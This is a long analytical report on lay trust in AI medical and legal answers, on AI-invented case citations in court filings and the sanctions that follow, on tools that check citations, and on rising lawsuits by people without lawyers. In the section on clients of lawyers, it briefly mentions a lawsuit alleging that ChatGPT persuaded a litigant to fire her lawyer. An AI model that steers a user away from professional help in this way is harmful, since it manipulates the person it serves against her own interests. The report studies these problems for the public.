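Other experiments have tested whether people recognise a bad answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 online participants rated answers to medical questions from HealthTap, a service where doctors answer patients. Some answers came from HealthTap's doctors and the others from GPT-3, an early model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy.

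In the first of three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, participants judged the answers without knowing their source.

| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
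| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers. They were about as willing to follow a poor answer as a good one, and the differences could be due to chance. The doctors' answers may have suffered from their style. Many were abrupt and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

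Shekar and colleagues provide good evidence that readers don't notice many of the faults that physicians see, but this doesn't mean that lay readers miss 87% of medical errors. An answer could count as low accuracy just because most of the physicians were unsure about it. The physicians may also have been too strict with the AI. Those who knew the source of each answer rated the accuracy of the AI's answers well below that of the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source found no significant difference.

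Lay people respond similarly to legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked lawyers and ChatGPT-4o the same 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. When they didn't know the source, they gave ChatGPT 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group gave 7.08 and 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally (7.42 and 7.30).

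These gaps are small, and giving a rating has no consequences for the participant. More worryingly, people were no more cautious when they knew that an answer came from a chatbot. Participants in a third experiment did better than chance at guessing the source of an answer, which means many people can recognise a chatbot's style, but that doesn't help them recognise an error.

In one of the questions, for example, someone wrote that their father had received a ticket for breaking section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. ChatGPT repeated this name and described the section as a ban on unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break the traffic order for a particular road. ChatGPT's answer is fluent, sympathetic and easier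 to follow than the lawyer's, and nothing in it would alert a reader who doesn't know British traffic law that it might be wrong.

People do have some defences against bad advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered about as much as its source. Expectations had a larger effect when the patient had chest discomfort than when the patient had high cholesterol. Participants were more willing to believe advice to seek emergency care for the chest discomfort than advice to treat it as acid reflux, even though the acid reflux version included facts that made a heart attack unlikely.

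This instinct would protect someone whose chatbot plays down chest pain. It may harm someone whose dangerous symptom seems harmless, since they may doubt a correct warning or accept a false reassurance. Landrum and colleagues did not test that case.

In one study, people who were sceptical of medicine rated an AI nurse as more competent, and a human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. Earlier research links such scepticism to lacking insurance or a regular doctor and to delaying medical visits. Some of the people most inclined to trust a chatbot may therefore have no professional who could correct its errors.

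### Decisions under stress

None of these experiments put people under real stress or a deadline. Landrum and colleagues' participants read about someone else's chest discomfort, and Bean and colleagues deliberately left out the urgency and stress of a life-threatening illness. A frightened person could plausibly check less and act sooner, but we can't tell from these studies how much this raises the harm. Fear might also make someone call an ambulance whatever the chatbot advises.

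The timing of health questions may make errors harder to catch. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Most doctors' surgeries are closed then, so users have fewer people to ask for a second opinion. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 41% of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For these users, an error could affect whether they seek care.

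### Checking a citation without a subscription

In principle, legal citations are easier to check than medical advice because each refers to a published document. If CourtListener has the decision, a tenant can compare the case names, look for any quoted words and read what the court decided. She also needs to know whether a later court has overruled it.

Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener has no information on whether a decision is still good law. Westlaw and Lexis mark decisions that later courts have rejected. A tenant can search the web for later cases that mention the decision, but may not understand how they affect it.

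If CourtListener finds nothing, she can search for the parties' names there and on the web, or try the court's own website. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page and doesn't cover state courts, where nearly all evictions take place. Some public law libraries let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis for free, which may be her best option if she can get there before the hearing. If she still can't find the case, she should usually leave it out, because losing a real authority is normally less damaging than citing an invented one.

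The same check is easier in Canada, because CanLII is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. A Canadian who can't find a recent case there has good reason to suspect that it is invented.

This assumes that the tenant knows she needs to check. American courts have said that self-represented litigants file invented citations partly because they don't know AI can make cases up, and partly because they have no effective way to verify the citations. Lawyers with database subscriptions have also filed invented cases, so access to a database doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. Still, Liu and colleagues warn that if safe use of AI requires a commercial database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky than going to court alone.

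### Software that checks citations

A second AI system could check for errors. To test this, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts. They planted the five types of citation error in half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before chatbots were common. The other 300 texts were the answers from Dahl and colleagues' study that had been checked against Westlaw. Altogether, about a quarter of the 4,499 citations contained an error.

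They tested the systems on 390 of the texts. The best-known measure of such a system is *recall*, the share of the errors that it finds. A system could achieve perfect recall by flagging everything, so the researchers also measured *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. If a quarter of the items in a text were wrong, a system that flagged every item would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of only 40%.

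| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-5, given up to 30 steps to search the web and CourtListener, found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Claude Code had the best F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A tenant who fears a fine for a single invented case might still prefer GPT-5 because it missed fewer errors.

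GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text, which would hinder a better model too.

Gaps in the free database CourtListener also cause false alarms. Gemini flagged 65.9% of the 132 genuine citations missing from it, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 through other searches, as a patient person could.

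False alarms will be more of a problem in practice than in the benchmark, because real documents contain fewer errors. Suppose a tenant's filing has 100 citations, seven of them false, close to GPT-5.1's rate in the drafting experiment. If the systems flag genuine citations about as often as they did in the benchmark, and each flag concerns one citation, GPT-5 would catch about six of the seven false citations but also flag about 37 genuine ones. Claude Code would catch four or five and flag about six genuine ones. Newer models may do better, but a full brief is harder to check than the benchmark's excerpts, which typically contained two citations. Even with these excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts.

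A lawyer can resolve each flag in a minute or two on Westlaw, but the tenant would have to check them in the same free databases where the software found no clear answer.

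## What happens when invented law reaches a court

If a person files a citation from an AI without noticing that it is false, the opponent and the judge are the next to read it. How they respond largely determines how much the person loses.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the source of the fake Varghese decision, was the first case to make the problem famous. Two lawyers had filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT made up, and Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. They were therefore sanctioned partly for their behavior, as well as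 for the citations, and later courts have often reasoned the same way. When a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), it wrote that a more forthcoming response would probably have brought a lighter sanction.

### Counting the decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of such decisions in 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions from any country in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed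 lawyers.

Most of the American entries involve self-represented litigants. Vaquill counted the rows in the database's download file on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 from the US. Of these, 885 (59%) named a self-represented litigant and 587 a lawyer, and most of the rest named judges, experts or prosecutors. The proportions have been stable. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) attributes 308 of the 524 American entries for 2025 to self-represented people (59%), and 405 of the 668 for 2026 up to 27 July (61%).

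In two national counts, self-represented people account for a larger share of incidents. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents in the UK. For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for wording that indicates the court could not verify an authority. He found 111 decisions, and in 87 of them self-represented litigants had submitted the fictitious cases.

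| Country and period | Source | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, to October 2026 | Vaquill, from Charlotin's file | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| UK, to October 2026 | Lee | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 | Macintosh Zheng | 111 | 78% | not stated |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Lee counts unrepresented companies and lawyers acting for themselves as litigants in person. Another 18% of his entries don't clearly fit either group. The Canadian decisions come from 42 courts and tribunals, and many people appear before tribunals without a lawyer. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he benefits if the problem looks serious, although the decisions he counted are public.

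The American total rose from 11 entries in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. It may now have peaked. Worldwide, Charlotin had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by the time of Robert's article in late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But his total had grown by 150 since 12 October, and only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions that had only just reached him. The recent figures will therefore probably rise. They also depend on Charlotin continuing the work, which he said is "really starting to feel a bit too much," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

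### What the counts leave out

An invented case enters the database only if someone notices it and the judge then writes about it in a decision that Charlotin can find. The fake cases in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, the dispute over the dog, were discovered only after they had appeared in a court order. The chance of detection probably depends on the opponent. A landlord's lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can expose a tenant's invented case in a minute, but if neither parent in a custody dispute has a lawyer, only the judge is left to notice it.

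Hicks points out that American state courts hear the vast majority of cases, but federal filings are much easier to search because PACER collects them in one place. Judges in eviction and family courts also often rule without a written opinion. So the disputes in which ordinary people have the most at stake are probably among the hardest to find.

Some cases also have more than one entry. Charlotin lists *Future Field Solutions* twice on the same day, under two spellings of the defendant's name, and a case brought by a man named Xiong appears three times because the court issued successive orders.

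A larger gap is the missing count of filings prepared with AI. Without that count, the 59% share doesn't show that self-represented people submit invented cases more often than lawyers do. Say 600 of the entries came from 60,000 AI-assisted filings by self-represented people, and 400 came from 20,000 by lawyers. Self-represented people would then account for most of the entries but have half the lawyers' error rate (1% against 2%). Lee gives the same warning about his own percentages.

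KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases. Some of those signs may be misleading, but with so many filings, the number of entries could grow quickly even if the error rate stayed level or fell. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that the law firm Fisher Phillips found a 49% rise in employment lawsuits by people without lawyers in 2025.

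Charlotin has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Macintosh Zheng calls the same kind of error systemic. The 1,492 entries are few compared with the roughly twenty million civil cases that American state courts receive each year, but that count is a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the real number is. Even when courts mention the problem, they often give little detail, and in 54 of the 111 Canadian decisions they did not identify the fictitious cases.

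The counts also miss people who never reach a courtroom, such as a tenant who loses her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. One unusual entry is *Lozano González v. Roberge*, in which a landlord in Quebec used ChatGPT to translate articles of the province's civil code, and the translation had a completely different meaning from the original. He asked the housing tribunal to let him take back his property before the lease ended. Charlotin reports that the tribunal refused but accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation. The error came to light because the landlord needed the tribunal's permission. If a similar translation had convinced a tenant that she had to move out, and she had done so, the error would not have been recorded because there would have been no hearing.

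### The duty to check applies to everyone

Castel's phrase "existing law" comes from Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. People who represent themselves sign their own filings. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025), a federal court in Colorado told one of them that "pro se litigants are subject to Rule 11 just as attorneys are."

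California's state courts have taken the same position. In *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), a child support case, the California Court of Appeal extended to self-represented litigants the warnings that earlier decisions had given to lawyers. It told them to be truthful at all times and "responsible in crafting any written arguments presented in this Court", according to *Sanctions*, a summary on a blog about California attorneys' fees. The court sanctioned nobody but said it could impose fines as well as disregard a brief.

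The Employment Tribunals, which hear workplace disputes in Britain, said in guidance of 22 June 2026 that they will treat invented authorities seriously, according to the barristers' chambers 3PB. Chatbots can also produce a large amount of material for the other side to check. In a later case, *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* (2026), Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* reports that a claimant used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, normally a short written outline, for the Employment Appeal Tribunal. A tribunal had already struck out his claim, so the skeleton argument cannot have caused that loss.

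A duty to check citations is hard on people who don't know that AI can invent cases. Ontario now requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Macintosh Zheng objects that a self-represented litigant who has never heard of hallucinations will sign in good faith. If any of those cases are invented, the certificate protects nobody, and the litigant has signed a false statement. Some judges require more than a signature. A federal court in Montana ordered Dennis Thornton, who represented himself, to file hard copies of every authority he cited. This forces a litigant to find the cases, but it also requires time and printing that would be a trivial burden for a law office.

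The best argument for holding lay people to the duty is that other people bear the consequences when they fail. In *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises Inc.*, Simpson told a Canadian tribunal about four cases that her chatbot had invented, one of them for a rule that was the opposite of the law. The owner of the opposing company, who also had no lawyer, did his own legal research to try to make sense of her submissions. The tribunal asked, "How can a self-represented party respond to a seemingly convincing legal argument" when nobody can find the case behind it? It accepted that Simpson had not known the cases were fake, but called her reckless about their accuracy and ordered her to pay C$500 for his time.

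### Warnings, fines and the heaviest penalties

Most self-represented litigants who file invented law receive little or no punishment. The table sorts Charlotin's entries for 20 to 29 May 2026, which cover 29 self-represented litigants and 20 cases involving lawyers. Most of the entries come from the US and Canada.

| Outcome | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty recorded | 8 | 4 |
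| Warning or admonishment | 14 | 3 |
| Fine or costs order | 3 | 2 |
| Filing struck or citation disregarded, or limits on future filings | 4 | 0 |
| Professional discipline, a referral for it, or removal from the case | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty still under consideration | 0 | 6 |
| Judgment reversed | 0 | 1 |

About three-quarters of the self-represented litigants received nothing worse than a warning. The three who had to pay owed $1,000, $100 and C$100. These figures cover only ten days, but longer periods give a similar picture. Strom reports at least 24 fines on self-represented Americans between mid-2023 and March 2026. Langham's tally has 308 such people for 2025 alone, so the courts probably fined fewer than 8% of them. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 27% of the American entries that involve lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Bloomberg Law reports that the New York judges who spared non-lawyers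 big fines handled at least 13 cases in about a year, six of them involving self-represented litigants.

In Langham's figures, American courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%) but in only 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%), and referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 59 to 21. The 2026 shares will rise somewhat, because judges usually order people to explain themselves before setting a penalty. Langham reads the figures as a crackdown and writes that judges' patience "has evaporated," but they don't show that the typical response has become harsher.

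Judges take a litigant's position into account. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, sued after his school district removed him from both jobs. He represented himself and used AI to write a motion that cited fictitious cases. The district's lawyers asked for $7,000 to cover their time. The judge fined him $500 and warned of a "more severe sanction" next time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield had already spent $1,800 on a certificate course about hallucinations and ethical AI. His case continued, and in April 2026 he was preparing for trial.

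The heaviest penalty Strom describes, more than $66,000, was then the largest sanction in the database. It was imposed on a man who had spent years in dispute over web addresses such as "a.com". He had apologised for AI errors but kept filing fake citations, and he said he was training five other people to sue the same defendants. His opponents' lawyers had asked for over $210,000. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented people whom courts sanction are "also vexatious litigants", meaning people who repeatedly bring groundless cases, and that the hallucination is often only one of many factors. He gave no figure for how many are vexatious, but if he is right, the largest penalties are a poor guide to what a tenant who makes an honest mistake can expect.

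Such awards are large mainly because they reimburse the other side's lawyers for time spent on the false citations. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500 on this basis, Bloomberg Law reports. A self-represented person's bill may therefore depend as much on what the opposing lawyers charge per hour as on what she did. The appeals court that ordered the self-represented California couple to pay their opponents' fees left the trial court to set the amount.

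Other penalties threaten the person's case. In January 2026, a federal court in Texas received a recommendation to dismiss *Peters v. Banner Health* "with prejudice", which would prevent Peters, a self-represented plaintiff, from ever bringing the case again. A Florida appeals court barred Robert Hinton Avery from filing anything more without a lawyer, so he can no longer use that court if he cannot afford one. In an immigration case, Canada's Federal Court removed Maryia Sinkova's written argument from its record because it cited six invented cases. Charlotin's entries don't give the full reasons for these orders, and courts usually reserve a filing ban for people with a history of groundless filings.

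The database mostly records how courts responded to the AI error, so someone who received only a warning may still have lost the rest of their case. In Michigan, a federal judge refused to consider Heidi Grossman Lepp's "Legal Analysis Report", which she had produced with ChatGPT, and denied her motion. In *Dineen Shibata v Kotchka*, the Arizona Court of Appeals set out the general rule that appellants waive arguments they don't support with adequate explanation or authority, and that people without lawyers get no special leniency. Under a rule like this, an appellant whose only authorities are fake may lose an argument that a real case would have supported.

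Many of these cases, though, would have failed even with genuine citations. In *Rotonde v. Stewart Title Insurance Co*, the plaintiff cited several cases that do not exist, but the New York judge dismissed all five claims because they came too late, repeated one another or had other legal defects. Al-Hamim's appeal over the stained carpet also failed for reasons other than its hallucinated citations.

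A chatbot may still have done harm by encouraging someone to bring a hopeless case or hold out for too large a settlement. Minh Vu, who defends businesses against disability claims, told Strom that AI can make up cases that convince people their position is strong. Another defence lawyer said that workers who represent themselves with the help of AI demand larger settlements and fight longer. Both lawyers represent the other side, so they may underrate the claims they face. But a worker who turns down a fair offer because of an invented case can lose far more than any fine in the table, and a judge may never hear about it.

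### Clients of lawyers who file fake cases

People who can afford lawyers depend on them to check that the law they cite is real. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* uses Charlotin's database to study 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors attributed to AI. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. One family-court lawyer accounted for four cases in 30 days.

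Most American law firms are small, so a 90% share may be close to what one would expect if every firm were equally likely to make the mistake. Pfefferkorn doesn't compare her figures with the make-up of the profession, so they don't establish that small firms are more careless. Her study does show that the consequences fall mostly on clients of small firms. These clients are often individuals with an injury, a divorce or a dispute with an employer, rather than companies whose own staff can read a brief before it goes out. Many of them are hardly better able to catch an error than the 160 self-represented litigants in the same download.

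One of the clearest examples is a Social Security appeal in Arizona over disability and retirement benefits, in which a judge found 12 of 19 cited cases to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). The court struck the brief and withdrew the out-of-state lawyer's permission to appear. It later reversed its sanctions, then reinstated these two sanctions on other grounds, according to Charlotin's entry for *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*. The client, who had done nothing wrong, was left without a brief or that lawyer. In a similar appeal in Michigan, a lawyer cited an invented case and the court only issued a warning.

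Judges can respond to invented law in ways that spare the client. Xiong's case in California is labeled "HC" on the docket, for habeas corpus, a challenge to a person's detention. When the court found invented cases in the filings in January 2026, it ordered the lawyer to tell the client and the office staff about the errors. In May it decided against sanctions. Such an order does the detainee little harm, whereas striking the petition could have prolonged the detention.

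In other cases, the court's response harms the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York responded to a lawyer's false citations with sanctions that ended the case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In Tel Aviv, a court dismissed a claim because a lawyer had cited an invented case. Hiring a large firm does not guarantee better checking. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers from two firms, including K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers, filed a brief with false citations and then a corrected version that still contained some. The firms had to pay $31,100, and the judge in charge of evidence disputes struck every version of the brief and refused the client's request for evidence from the insurer.

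Penalties that protect the public may also leave current clients without a lawyer. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from continuing to represent the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A federal court in Florida suspended Thomas Grant Neusom for a year, and he had to notify his existing clients. Those clients then needed a new lawyer mid-case, and some may not have been able to pay for a second one. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000. A court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find that lawyer incompetent to practise.

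Represented clients have one advantage, which is that the court usually fines the lawyer instead of them. They may also be able to sue the lawyer for negligence, although few American states require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. Self-represented litigants pay their own fines and have no lawyer to sue. It is unsettled whether they could recover anything from the chatbot's maker, though an insurer has sued OpenAI over a litigant whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded to fire her lawyer.

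### Which losses can be repaired

Financial losses are the easiest to compensate, but a $1,000 fine that is a minor expense for a law firm may be a month's rent for a tenant.

A party whose brief is struck can often file a corrected one if the case can still proceed. In *SWSZ Holding v. SZ Global*, a Delaware court warned the self-represented party and allowed a new filing. A federal court in Connecticut dismissed a complaint by a man named Moales for lack of jurisdiction but gave him until 28 May 2025 to submit a revised one. Someone without a lawyer must still work out what was wrong and fix it in the time allowed.

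A dismissal "without prejudice" leaves a person free to sue again, but only until the legal time limit runs out. For example, American workers normally have 90 days to sue for discrimination after the federal agency that handles complaints tells them they may. If a court takes four months to dismiss the first case, a worker may be too late to refile even though the dismissal allows it.

Sometimes the delay itself causes harm that a later ruling cannot undo. An appeals court can reverse an eviction, but the landlord may have let the home to someone else by then. A parent who regains custody on appeal may already have spent months apart from a child. If a detainee's good argument fails because the lawyer supported it with an invented case, a later ruling may free him, but he will have been locked up in the meantime.

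Early correction gives people the best chance of avoiding these losses. Ralph Massetti, who represented himself, filed a complaint containing citations that the court could not find. In January 2026 a federal court in Florida recommended against sanctioning him, partly because he had tried to correct them. The chances are less certain after a ruling. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and the judge in *H. C. v. Contreras* as users of AI. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in that case and sent it back, but the ex-husband in *Torres Campos* did not get a second chance.

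## Who lacks other help, and whether a flawed chatbot beats none

Whether chatbots leave people worse off overall depends on what help those people would otherwise have had, so the fines and dismissals that follow invented citations aren't enough to tell.

### Who asks the questions

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal funding to legal aid offices, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, with 92% of the civil legal problems that affected them substantially. Judges can seldom make up for this. Saxena reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) that panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026 described judges who manage more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a four-hour morning, that leaves less than two and a half minutes for each case.

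People without help don't necessarily use chatbots more than others do. In the survey of older Americans mentioned earlier, people with inadequate health literacy had higher odds of having asked ChatGPT for medical information, but so did people with graduate degrees. In law, Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* lists bankruptcy and child custody among the areas where people are most likely to turn to consumer chatbots. People in bankruptcy are short of money, but parents in a custody dispute may not be.

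American federal courts record who has a lawyer and who asks for the filing fee to be waived, which allows a more direct test. Among people who sue without a lawyer, those whose documents look AI-written are not clearly poorer than the rest. So the evidence that people without other help ask chatbots more questions is weaker than the evidence that they have more to lose from a wrong answer.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

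*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of the cases had a self-represented party. The share then rose to 16.8% in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
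| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of the facts. In patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise, the self-represented share hardly changed. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

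Cases with lawyers on both sides did not become rarer. The simplest explanation is that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. But Shah and Levy point out that some people may have dropped their lawyers while new cases with lawyers replaced theirs. The distinction affects net harm because someone who would have done nothing gives up much less by relying on a chatbot than someone who would have hired a lawyer.

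Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 24%.

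The 18% covers complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented people, so it is not the share of self-represented people who use AI, though people often misread it that way. The sample probably contains too few complaints by self-represented people, because it comes from an archive to which mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, their rate is higher than 18%.

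### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy argue only that the break in a twenty-year pattern is hard to explain without AI. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Everyone with an internet connection got access to each new chatbot at the same time, so there is no comparison group. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call the increase "technology-driven", which goes further than their evidence.

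In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Tashea argues that economic hardship explains the rise in filings at least as well as AI does. Filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't pay a lawyer. Tashea also points to politics. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, so more people had to bring such cases themselves.

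The debt argument fits the data poorly, because people sued by creditors are defendants, and the number of cases with self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still lead more people to sue, for instance to stop a foreclosure. The political changes could have contributed to the jump of about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025, but not to the earlier growth. In fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office, the courts already received about 8,300 more of these cases than the long-run annual average.

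Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to separate AI from other causes by using prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners also file many lawsuits without lawyers, but presumably have much less access to chatbots. In 89 federal districts, self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions by fiscal 2025, or by 5.7 points after an adjustment for the earlier trend. The comparison removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a more helpful clerk's office. It can't fully remove hardship, which affects people outside prison differently. (All three authors work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though their court results don't depend on those tests.)

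Sources disagree about whether earlier downturns led more people to represent themselves in court. Shah and Levy write that the Great Recession did not change the self-represented share of cases. Tashea reads their data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% of the federal docket between 2008 and 2012. Zhang and colleagues put the share between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades before the recent rise, which supports Shah and Levy. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the recent rise, but nobody can say how much.

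Tashea's objection to AI detectors is better founded. Pangram is proprietary, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not include legal text. Detectors can also mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, and can miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. In one study Tashea cites, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

In Shah and Levy's own sample, Pangram raised one false alarm in 800 older complaints. That is a good result on real legal documents, but it is weak evidence of how much AI text Pangram misses. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then adjusted the detectors using a test set of filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented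 citations make AI use almost certain. Their adjusted estimate for Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to the more than a third mentioned earlier. The exact level is uncertain, but two different methods indicate that AI drafting has become common. KQED reports that the growth is especially strong among people without lawyers.

### How AI-flagged lawsuits end

More lawsuits are a benefit only if some of them achieve something. Cohen-Sasson (*The New Pro Se*, 2026) compared self-represented people whose complaints look AI-written with those whose complaints don't. He found nearly the same overall rise as Shah and Levy, with self-represented plaintiffs' share of federal civil filings growing from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after. He then studied 12,842 of their complaints, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other federal laws.

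Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose instead of using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints with a high combined score. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored high, so he subtracted that background rate. Among complaints written without a court template, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints of this type from after the release.

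| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last three rows cover only cases that had ended. The differences in dismissals and early endings are statistically significant, while those in fee waivers and wins are not. The win rates are especially uncertain because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of them (6.4%).

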